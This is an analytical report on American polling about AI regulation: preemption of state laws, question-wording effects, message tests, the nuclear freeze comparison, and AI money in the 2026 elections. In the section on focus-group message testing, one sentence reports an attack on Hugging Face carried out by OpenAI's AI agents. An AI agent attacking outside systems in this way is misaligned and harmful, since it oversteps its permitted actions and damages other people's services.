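Other questions in the survey gave respondents stronger reasons to object. Seventy per cent agreed that Congress should not prohibit state regulation because doing so could weaken protections for children online. And 81% agreed with a statement that called AI exciting but risky and said "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". These results reflect concern about child safety and the appeal of the wording more than views on preemption. The 59% figure is more useful, but it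 combines the policy with a budget bill that many voters already disliked.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank that has warned against preemption, used shorter questions. Its *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) describes a survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024. When the question did not mention children, 55% opposed the ten-year block and 18% favoured it. In November the institute asked whether voters supported or opposed Congress using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* (2025) reports that 57% were opposed, 19% were in favour and 24% were unsure. The institute claims that majorities "across parties" opposed the idea, but only 43% of Trump voters did, with 25% in favour and 32% unsure.

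Demand Progress polled 2,257 likely voters in the same month about how Democratic leaders should respond to preemption. Its *Voters Want Jeffries & Schumer to Fight AI Deregulation* (2025) reports that 70% of Democrats and 79% of independents wanted the party's leaders in Congress to oppose a preemption bill. When the question named Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer and called preemption "Republicans' policy", 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted the two leaders to work hard to block it. That label gives Democrats a reason to reject preemption before they have thought about state laws. But party loyalty cannot explain all of the opposition, since independents were more opposed than Democrats on both questions.

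### Preemption as one national policy

TechNet, an association of technology companies, commissioned two Morning Consult polls on preemption. Both asked respondents to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), conducted in June, 71% of 2,065 registered voters chose the national policy. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), conducted from 22 to 24 November, 71% of 1,978 voters did. Demand Progress began its own poll on 24 November.

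| Poll | What respondents were asked about | For preemption or a national policy | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year block in the budget bill | 25% | 59% | about 16% |
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Ten-year block | 18% | 55% | about 27% |
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
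| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Block in a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |

TechNet's surveys have real strengths: the samples were large, the association published every question in order, and the main result was stable. In each survey, the same respondents answered the main question again near the end, after reading about more than 1,000 state AI bills, struggling startups and competition from China. Only one of the questions in between gave an argument for letting states lead. Support for a national policy still rose by only about four points, to 76% in June and 75% in November, so most people had evidently made their choice without needing the industry's arguments.

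It is less clear what they chose, because the question did not say that states would lose any power or what the national policy would contain. A voter who wanted Congress to pass a strict safety law could pick the same answer as one who wanted almost no regulation. Voters could not choose both state and federal rules, which 73% wanted in Common Sense Media's poll. Linda Moore, TechNet's president, nevertheless used the 76% in an article about whether Congress should pause state AI laws, a step the question had not mentioned.

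The November survey also compared two wordings of one claim. About half the respondents read that "individual states" should not control AI development for the whole country, and the others read the same claim about "large states like California or Texas". Among those who read the general wording, 17% disagreed, compared with 23% of those who read the version naming states. If Morning Consult assigned the versions at random, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Californians and Texans may have objected to losing influence, or the names may have reminded people of state laws they liked.

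### How one law can fit both descriptions

Campaigners and industry often described the same measure in different terms. Common Sense Media said the 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI while adding no federal protections. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* described it as a way to prevent an "unworkable patchwork" of conflicting state laws. Both descriptions fit a law that removes state rules and adds no federal ones, but "one national standard" does not, because such a law sets no standard. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from several organisations to Congress, nevertheless argues that preemption ensures "a single, predictable standard" while a national framework is still being developed.

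Once Congress writes a standard, both sides' slogans can be accurate. Suppose one state requires outside audits of powerful AI models and most states require nothing. Congress then passes a law that makes developers publish a safety plan and bars states from requiring more. The law replaces many sets of rules with one and stops a state from protecting people as it had chosen. Residents of most states gain a protection, but residents of the state with audits lose a stronger one.

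The argument over federal legislation in 2026 followed this pattern. Backers of a federal framework wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that protections should not depend on "your zip code". In June, the Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) described a bill by two members of Congress as blocking any state law on the development of AI models. It reported that wide majorities in both members' districts opposed weakening protections against catastrophic risk. "Weaken" is as loaded as "patchwork", and few voters would say they wanted weaker protection from a catastrophe.

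### Answers that hold under both descriptions

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute gave likely voters a middle option of letting states regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation". Half chose it, while 20% thought states should be free to set their own AI rules, 16% thought states should not be allowed to regulate AI, and 14% were unsure. The middle option was also the most popular among Democrats (54%), Republicans (47%) and independents (48%).

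People in that middle half can truthfully side with either campaign. If a pollster asks about blocking state AI laws while Congress has passed nothing, they will object, along with the 20% who want states to stay free to regulate, for a total of 70%. If a pollster asks whether the country should have one policy or fifty, they can choose one policy, along with the 16% who would bar state regulation now. That total is 66%, close to TechNet's 71%. The middle position probably also attracted some people because it looked moderate.

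In polls from both sides, then, most Americans want national rules for AI, and most do not want to stop states from regulating it before those rules exist. Polls with other sponsors are consistent with this. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of registered voters thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, compared with 39% for state governments. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, found that 62% thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home.

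Republican opinion on preemption is harder to summarise because it differs between states. Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and policies of an imaginary candidate and asked whether each policy made people more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting limits on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates among Republican-leaning voters in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but helped them in the states where he did worst. Republicans in a Democratic state may see preemption as protection from their own legislature, though Toscano and Stone did not ask voters for their reasons.

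None of these polls asked directly whether a federal law should cancel stricter state laws or set a minimum that states could exceed, which is the main question for anyone drafting one. TechNet's November survey offers a hint, since 70% agreed that national standards could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Because 71% chose a single national policy, at least 41% of respondents (71 + 70 − 100) must have done both. More than half of those who wanted one policy therefore expected states to keep some role, although agree-or-disagree statements tend to exaggerate agreement.

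### A test for commissioned polls

Five checks catch most of the problems in these two disputes.

1. Read the full question, not the summary. TechNet's *New Poll* (2025) says 68% agreed that state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI. The statement respondents saw said "national security standards", which few people would expect a city or state to set. Readers can spot the missing word only because TechNet published the questionnaire.

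2. Look at what came before it. Two questions before TechNet's November respondents first chose between one policy and fifty, they had considered a statement that a single national standard would keep the country competitive.

3. Note who is named, including parties and unpopular bills. Names make a poll a better guide to how a campaign might go and a worse guide to what people think of the policy.

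4. List the costs on each side. The Chamber mentioned only the costs of passing SB 1047, and the bill's supporters in May mentioned only the dangers of having no such law. TechNet attached no cost to a national policy, such as the loss of a stricter state law.

5. Ask what is missing. Demand Progress's press release gives Republicans' views on the influence of technology companies but not on preemption. The Chamber's memo reports "great concern" among voters that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation, yet none of its five published questions asked about that. Lists of polls need the same check. Public Citizen has a section on public opposition to preemption that includes the polls by Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies and leaves out both of TechNet's.

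## Do specific proposals outpoll general warnings about risk?

Some campaigners for AI regulation start with the danger, expecting people who fear a catastrophe to support whatever would prevent it. Others start with a concrete measure such as compulsory testing, which voters might support regardless of what they think about extinction. The claim that proposals "poll better" than warnings could mean that more people support the proposal than share the worry, that people like a policy more once they know how it would work, or that warnings do little to change minds about policy. Polls can test some of these claims much better than others.

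### How worried people are

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of American adults were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. People who were deeply worried about both still had to pick one, so the share who worry about autonomous AI could be higher than 33%.

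The level of worry varies with the wording of the question. In YouGov's April 2023 polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The rise to 73% in Quinnipiac's survey may be partly real, because that survey followed warnings about rogue AI agents. But it is also much easier to worry that a technology could "potentially threaten" human survival than that it would end the human race. Blue Rose Research found in January 2026 that 69% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful to people, while 17% expected it to be mostly beneficial. Yet its respondents were split almost evenly, 44% to 41%, between optimism and pessimism about AI's future development. Many of them may not have been thinking of superintelligence when they answered that question.

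### Why worry and support cannot be ranked against each other

Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards by 86% to 9%. How far that puts the proposal ahead of the warning depends on which levels of concern are counted. The gap is 13 points using the 73% figure for concern, but 48 points counting only people who were very concerned. Neither cut-off is the natural equivalent of "support", because a question about concern measures how strongly people feel, while a question about a proposal asks them to compare a policy with doing without it. Someone can be only mildly worried about a risk and still firmly support a policy to reduce it.

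Campaigners could use the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey to argue that worry about AI is either less or more popular than compulsory safety tests, depending on which question they cite. Among likely voters, 71% supported the tests and 56% were more concerned than excited about AI. But 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure it was addressed.

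In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of adults supported independent standards and 73% said they were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% supported the standards without saying they were concerned. That is at least about half of the 27% who were unconcerned or undecided. People evidently don't need to fear extinction to want safety rules. They may be thinking of misuse or distrust the companies.

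Worry and support tend to go together. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated, while political ideology made no clear difference. But because the researchers did not assign levels of worry at random, this result cannot show that frightening people would create more supporters.

### Principles and mechanisms in the same survey

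The AI Policy Institute's survey included both broad principles and named mechanisms. The principles scored higher.

| Item | Format | Opposing argument | For | Against | Not sure | For, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | Agree or disagree | No | 86% | 6% | 9% | 93% |
| The risk of losing control is serious, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | Agree or disagree | No | 84% | 7% | 9% | 92% |
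| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | Agree or disagree | No | 82% | 8% | 10% | 91% |
| Safety tests by companies, required by law | Support or oppose | Yes | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Support or oppose | Yes | 59% | 23% | 18% | 72% |

The specificity, the format and the presence of a counterargument all changed together, so we can't tell from these results which of them lowered support.

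Question format alone could account for the gap between the principles and the testing bill. If the pull towards agreement were as strong here as in Hill and Roberts' question about narrow election defeats, removing it would lower support for all three principles to about the bill's level. The true effect here could be much smaller, but nobody has measured it. Unsure respondents also account for part of the gap, since leaving them out narrows the difference between the off switch and the testing bill from 15 points to about nine.

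In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, respondents chose from a list of positions on superhuman AI, and 64% wanted developers never to build it or to wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Those positions are close in meaning to the statement about AI smarter than humans that 82% agreed with in June 2026. The surveys were eight months apart and described the technology differently, but some of the 18-point difference is probably because respondents chose from a list in the first survey and judged a single statement in the second.

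Human control of AI is also popular in other question formats. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents wanted the government to give it high priority, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. The poll asked them to rate priorities rather than agree with a statement, so the result is good evidence that the aim itself has wide appeal. It is weaker evidence of support for any law, because respondents could rate every priority highly, and about as many gave the same rating to protecting American workers.

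Agreement on an aim can also hide disagreement about how to achieve it. The AI Policy Institute notes that its off-switch question named no mechanism, and it describes three places where a government or company could intervene: governments could license the supply of specialised chips, a developer could restrict what a running model does or cut off customers' access, and someone could disconnect a data centre's power or network. Chip licensing would require a large new bureaucracy, but many respondents may have pictured a plug in a wall. In one of the focus groups for *UK Compass*, a participant dismissed fears of losing control because you could "pull the plug out and it's gone". People who picture this can endorse an off switch without supporting any new regulation.

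### An experiment that would separate format from content

A split-sample experiment could show how much support a proposal loses when it names a mechanism. The pollster would take one aim, such as being able to shut down a dangerous system, and randomly give each respondent one of four questions about it.

| | Agree or disagree | Support or oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Aim only | The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. | Would you support or oppose a law requiring an off switch for the most powerful AI systems? |
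| Aim and mechanism | The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, controlled by a federal office. | Would you support or oppose a law requiring an off switch, controlled by a federal office, for the most powerful AI systems? |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of naming the federal office, and comparing the columns the effect of the format. Every version would need the same "not sure" option and either the same opposing argument or none. The pollster could then add another random split to test the effect of that argument.

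The institute's sample of 1,007 would be large enough for such an experiment to detect an effect that made up most of a 15-point gap. With the institute's weighting, each comparison would have a margin of error of about ±7 points if support were near 75%. A pollster would need roughly 4,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. Finding out whether the mechanism mattered more in one format than in the other would take a larger sample, because the margin of error on that comparison is twice as wide.

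However, the pollster would need to test more than one mechanism. Some people might object to a federal office controlling the switch but happily let independent engineers do it. A pollster who tested only the federal office could mistake their dislike of government for a dislike of detailed proposals.

### Comparing many proposals at once

Support varies widely among fairly specific proposals, even when the same people rate them all on the same scale. *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (Short and Casper, 2025) surveyed 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York in March 2025 about 18 policy objectives. Majorities supported 17 of them. Average support ranged from 91% for labelling AI-generated content to 38% for slowing the overall pace of AI development. Across all the proposals, 80% of answers from liberal-leaning respondents and 67% from conservative-leaning ones were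 supportive.

The 53-point range is about twice as wide as the gap between the highest principle and the lowest mechanism in the AI Policy Institute's survey. A campaign's choice of proposal may therefore matter more than how much detail it gives. The sample was small and came from three states that usually vote Democratic, but neither problem could easily produce such a large difference between two answers from the same people.

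The 38% for slowing AI is much harder to reconcile with Quinnipiac's poll, in which 77% wanted American companies to slow down or stop. Eighteen months of AI news between the surveys may explain part of the gap. The format probably contributed too, since Quinnipiac's respondents chose a pace of development, whereas Short and Casper's could reject a slowdown and still support more than a dozen other measures.

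Fathom's *AI Governance* describes a survey that covered the same subjects in several question formats. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, first asked respondents how important various principles were for a good future with AI. It then attached drawbacks to the principles, and finally made respondents choose between competing aims. The survey reached 2,036 people between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

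Support for the most popular principles barely changed when the question mentioned a drawback. Accountability was important to 87% of respondents even if it exposed companies to liability, and verification was important to 86% even if it slowed innovation. International cooperation was much less popular, with support from 47%, or 34% if the United States had to cede control. Since 83% wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence until its risks were better understood, at least 36% (83 − 47) wanted a slowdown but didn't support cooperation, which might be the only way to make other countries slow down too.

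Even the 34% depends on the question format. When Fathom made respondents choose between international coordination and full American control, coordination won 49% to 41%. Both questions posed much the same trade-off, but respondents could withhold support in the first and had to take a side in the second.

The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 and found a similar split between wanting oversight and agreeing on who should provide it (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems six or higher, and 48% rated it ten. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked a multinational or a public-private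 partnership.

Multinational bodies got more support in RAND's survey than in Fathom's, probably because RAND's list did not mention that the United States might lose control. A list of six arrangements was also bound to split the answers of people who all wanted oversight. The result doesn't show that most of them would reject a law that named their second choice.

Extra detail can turn people against a restriction. For Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open-ended questions in March and April 2026. They leaned against AI in warfare in general, but when Slingshot described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more people supported it than opposed it. Many distinguished analysing information from making the decision. A campaign for a ban on military AI could start with a majority and lose it once opponents described a particular use.

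*Governing Artificial Intelligence* provides stronger evidence about which details matter, because its conjoint experiment varied them at random. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between policy packages for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a package that put safety first than one that put innovation first. That was about four times the effect of changing who would regulate or at what level.

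The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety if both packages in some pairs had the same aim, as is usual in such experiments. If that happened in half of the pairs, people chose safety over innovation by about 62% to 38% in the rest. That margin is still much smaller than in Gallup's poll, where respondents preferred rules to speed by 80% to 9%. Respondents in the experiment had to judge whole packages and could not answer "not sure", and careless answers would have pushed the result towards an even split.

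The effect of the mechanism also varied by country. Americans preferred governments to technology companies as regulators, while Brazilians slightly preferred the companies. Across the seven countries, people had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace. The experiment can't show whether naming a mechanism wins more support than leaving it out, because every package named one.

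A specific mechanism can also be as popular as any general principle, as Verasight found when it asked about independent review, although that question had no "not sure" option. When naming a mechanism lowers support, it is often because the mechanism makes people think of something they dislike, such as a government they distrust or a loss of national control.

### What people believe after reading a warning

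Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

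In each experiment, some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. A change of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step. On a ten-point scale, the June effect was 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, we would expect about three to pass the usual 5% test by chance.

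The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the May experiment, participants who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. In the larger June experiment, those who read about extinction rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In June, people in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

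Campaigners can therefore warn about extinction without much risk of making people forget about bias or job losses. The experiments don't show whether those warnings would win support for a policy. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies in the May experiment, but their article is mainly about how people rated the risks.

### Whether messages change support for policies

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment in which researchers gave 482 parents information suggesting that unrestricted AI tools weaken children's quantitative reasoning, and gave another 511 no such information. Both groups initially believed that AI improved those skills. The informed parents came to believe that AI harmed those skills in the long run, a change of 0.43 standard deviations relative to the other group. They also became more supportive of collective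 restrictions on AI tools, but their own demand for the tools did not change.

These results are less contradictory than they seem, because a parent who thinks a tool is harmful may still buy it if other children will have it, while preferring a rule that applies to everyone. Voters could react the same way to warnings about AI at work, where refusing to use it might put them at a disadvantage. But the experiment was about a familiar harm to respondents' own children, so an extinction warning might have much less effect.

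In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested the effect of positive messages about AI's impact on the environment. Participants who read them became more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies to help others adopt AI. Positive messages as well as warnings therefore seem able to shift opinion on AI policy, and companies usually have far more money for advertising than campaigners do.

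*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three experiments that the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, ran with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants spent at least 30 seconds on a short message about what AI is and how it can reproduce bias, then answered questions about their understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent harm. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had read nothing.

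This design can show that a message changed people's answers, but not whether its particular argument caused the change. Reading anything about AI and bias might have had a similar effect. The institute also tested many messages against many outcomes at the 5% significance level, so some apparent successes could be due to chance. The messages did not mention extinction, and the fieldwork began before ChatGPT's release, when people had much less experience of AI. The experiments are therefore more relevant to campaigns against biased algorithms than to those about catastrophic risk.

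### Which messages people find persuasive

Message tests often measure which argument people prefer, not whether it changes their views. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

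Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about extinction did worst. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should build support for AI regulation through everyday concerns instead of existential risk.

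The test supports a narrower conclusion. A message scored well if people picked it as the most compelling more often than the least compelling, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. People are also poor judges of what would make them sign a petition. Finally, three messages are too few to represent a theme. In the mental health group, one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average.

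Trippenbach and colleagues also report that about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Their 2025 survey of five countries found 57% concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. People express similar levels of concern when asked about one worry at a time, but extinction comes last when they have to choose between worries.

*UK Compass* compared a specific proposal with a general warning more directly. Participants listened to five recorded messages and turned a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment, with 50 as neutral. One message proposed giving the government's AI Security Institute the legal power to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. Another warned about runaway AI and called for human control and safeguards, without naming a body to provide them.

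The proposal for a regulator ended at 72.2 and the warning at 66.1, the lowest of the five messages. Scores rose by 11 to 18 points in each of the researchers' six groups of the public as listeners heard what powers the regulator would have. Describing a mechanism apparently made this message more persuasive, whereas in the AI Policy Institute's polling, named mechanisms had scored below principles.

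But scores rose during all five messages, so some of the increase may have come from hearing the argument develop. The two messages also differed in subject and tone. *UK Compass* concludes that messages work best when they name a responsible party, a concrete harm and a remedy, which is plausible but hard to establish from five recordings. A fairer test would have been to add the same regulator to the warning and play both versions of the warning to randomly assigned groups.

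A concrete example may strengthen a warning as much as a mechanism strengthens a proposal. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in the United States. In the first, participants heard references to Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and many thought the talk of future dangers was fearmongering. In the second, the researchers replaced those references with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the dangers as implausible. Focus groups are small, and because the researchers removed the famous names when they added the attack, either change could have helped.

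The largest set of message experiments measured support for Democrats, not for AI policies. Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 short videos in surveys between January 2025 and March 2026 and estimated how much each one increased that support. Videos with a populist message about AI increased it more, on average, than videos on other topics. One of these populist videos predicted that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promised guaranteed work, health care and housing, paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI.

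That video contained both a warning and a proposal, so its success can't show which one persuaded people. Viewers may also have liked the attack on billionaires more than either. The video did not mention testing AI models, and an argument can win votes for a party without increasing support for such testing.

### How long the effects last

FrameWorks and Blue Rose showed people messages and measured the effects in the same survey, and Hoes and Gilardi did not invite anyone back for a later experiment. Their results show what people think just after reading a headline or watching a video. By the time those people vote, they will have heard many other arguments, and a small effect could easily have disappeared.

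The British test suggests that reactions can change within minutes. After the recordings ended, the researchers asked people for a considered rating of each message. The warning about runaway AI had done worst on the dial, but most groups now rated it much higher. A message about innovation and growth, which had started with the highest score, fell with several groups and finished last, at 67.1. A campaign that tested its messages only by dial would have dropped the warning and kept the growth message. To learn which one still worked by polling day, it would have to ask the same people weeks later whether they supported the policy.

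## From poll majorities to votes and laws: the nuclear freeze and the 2026 US elections

A poll majority shows which side people take when asked, but not how much they care, whether they would change their vote over the issue, or whether anyone in power has a reason to act. In the early 1980s, American peace campaigners took their proposal for a nuclear freeze, which was about as popular as most AI policy proposals are now, to voters and to Congress.

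### The nuclear freeze

Nuclear freeze campaigners wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal fit in one sentence, and supporters could understand it without knowing anything about missiles. In March 1982, 88% of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it, according to *Nuclear Freeze campaign*, an encyclopaedia article. Members of Congress introduced freeze resolutions the same month. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982) cites a Gallup poll in which more than three quarters of Americans wanted both countries to halve their arsenals, a much bigger step than a freeze.

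A New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982 found 72% in favour of a freeze. But most respondents opposed a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union stronger, or that would let either side cheat without being caught. Opponents of the freeze stressed these conditions. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), published the day after that November's referendums, conceded that the idea appealed to many voters. But it argued that for two decades the public had consistently opposed any agreement that made the United States inferior or relied on the Soviets to police themselves.

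Support for the freeze may still have been real, because campaigners had put the same conditions into their proposal. New Jersey's ballot question was about a "mutual" freeze, and a television advertisement quoted in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* promised "strict safeguards against cheating". The two sides largely agreed on what the public wanted but disagreed about whether a freeze would deliver it. A poll can't settle that kind of dispute, which also arises with an AI pause that depends on China.

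The referendums of 1982 came unusually close to a national vote on a single policy. According to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a set of documents for students, ten states and 37 cities and counties voted on the freeze, which gave 30% of American voters a say. In November it won in eight of the nine states that voted, losing only in Arizona, and it carried every county in New Jersey. About 60% of votes cast on the freeze that year were in favour, well below the 72% in the May poll, and in California only about 52% were. The results did not bind the federal government.

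Support for the freeze did not always extend to the people promoting it. In a poll for TIME after the referendums, 39% agreed with President Reagan's claim that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders, which the magazine called totally unsupported. Yet a vast majority in the same poll disagreed with Reagan's view that his military build-up must not slow down.

The Chicago Council on Foreign Relations' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* (1983) found that many leaders in government, business, universities, the press and other fields were also closer to the public than to Reagan on arms control. The council surveyed 341 of these leaders, and Gallup interviewed 1,547 adults from the general public.

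Congress responded slowly and weakly. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. It passed a diluted version by 278 to 149 in May 1983, and within weeks voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. Many members evidently voted for the popular freeze while still supporting the weapons it was meant to stop. The Senate set the freeze aside that October.

Campaigners had also tried to unseat opponents of the freeze in elections. In 1982 one group ran nearly identical advertisements against ten Republicans in Congress, including Robert Michel, the party's leader in the House, who kept his seat. In 1984 the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost to Reagan, who won 49 of the 50 states and 59% of the vote. If about 70% of those voters still favoured a freeze, as polls in 1983 suggested, then at least 29% (70 + 59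 − 100) both favoured it and voted for Reagan, which would be about half of his supporters.

They had plenty of other reasons to vote for Reagan, including the economic recovery. He had also given people worried about nuclear war another source of hope by proposing a missile defence in 1983 and promising to negotiate. Some historians therefore think the movement succeeded indirectly, because the majority influenced what the government did even though it never got the policy it had voted for. They point to the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles.

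The comparison with AI is limited because a freeze needed Soviet consent, whereas Congress could require American companies to test their models whatever other countries did. But the freeze shows that a proposal can have around 70% support in polls and win a smaller majority in referendums without becoming law or deciding a presidential election.

### Where AI ranked among voters' concerns

Political scientists call the importance people attach to an issue its salience. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important issue facing the country, either from a list or in their own words. Asking without a list is a stricter test of AI's salience, because nothing in the question reminds people of AI.

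AI was not near the top when voters in 2026 were asked to name their most important issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten midterm voters named the economy and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues. In July, Emerson College Polling found that 28% of likely voters chose threats to democracy, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare. That leaves at most 16% for AI and every other issue combined. Yet 63% of the same voters were more concerned than excited about AI.

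These questions probably understate AI's influence, because each voter could give only one answer. Someone who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill would naturally choose the economy.

The polls do not show how AI's rank changed during the year, but campaign spending suggests that politicians thought it was rising. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's attempts to influence the debate had made AI more visible to voters. By November, data centres had featured in television advertisements worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Campaigns tend to spend on subjects they expect to win votes, but advertising on that scale also makes people care about a subject they might otherwise have ignored.

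### Trust in the parties

Even voters who care about AI need to see a difference between the parties on the issue before it can affect their vote, and in September 2026 many did not. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Another 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more, a difference well within the margin of error.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 31% approved of President Trump on AI and 67% disapproved. The Democrats gained little from this. In Emerson's July poll, they led the Republicans by 11 points in voting intentions for Congress, but two months later they led by only two points on AI. The polls surveyed different groups, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, if AI had been a major reason for the Democrats' lead, more people would probably have trusted them on it.

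### The primaries

Much of the money spent on AI policy in 2026 came from super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

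Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's candidates won Republican primaries in two Texas districts and one North Carolina district in March, after the group spent $500,000 to $750,000 supporting each. These early wins are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, since Trump had endorsed at least one of the candidates and super PACs often back people who are likely to win anyway.

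The most expensive contest was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher after Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reports that after winning he pledged to pursue the same agenda as Bores. Groups on the safety side spent $19 million by Fortune's count, far more than the industry did. Because the two leading candidates agreed on AI, voters had to choose between them on other grounds, and the result doesn't show that they rejected AI regulation.

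### The midterms

The Democrats won control of Congress in November, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes partly to anger over data centres. The table shows the contests in which AI money or data centres were most prominent.

| Contest | Role of AI | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Industry groups spent $4.1–4.8 million (counts differ) on Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline" | Graham lost | National swing to the Democrats; attacks over living costs and loyalty to Trump |
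| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown attacked Jon Husted over public money for data centres | Husted lost | National swing; Brown was a well-known former senator |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost | National swing in a toss-up seat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future helped Laurie Buckhout win her primary; a group favouring AI rules opposed her in November | Buckhout lost | National swing; her opponent already held the seat |
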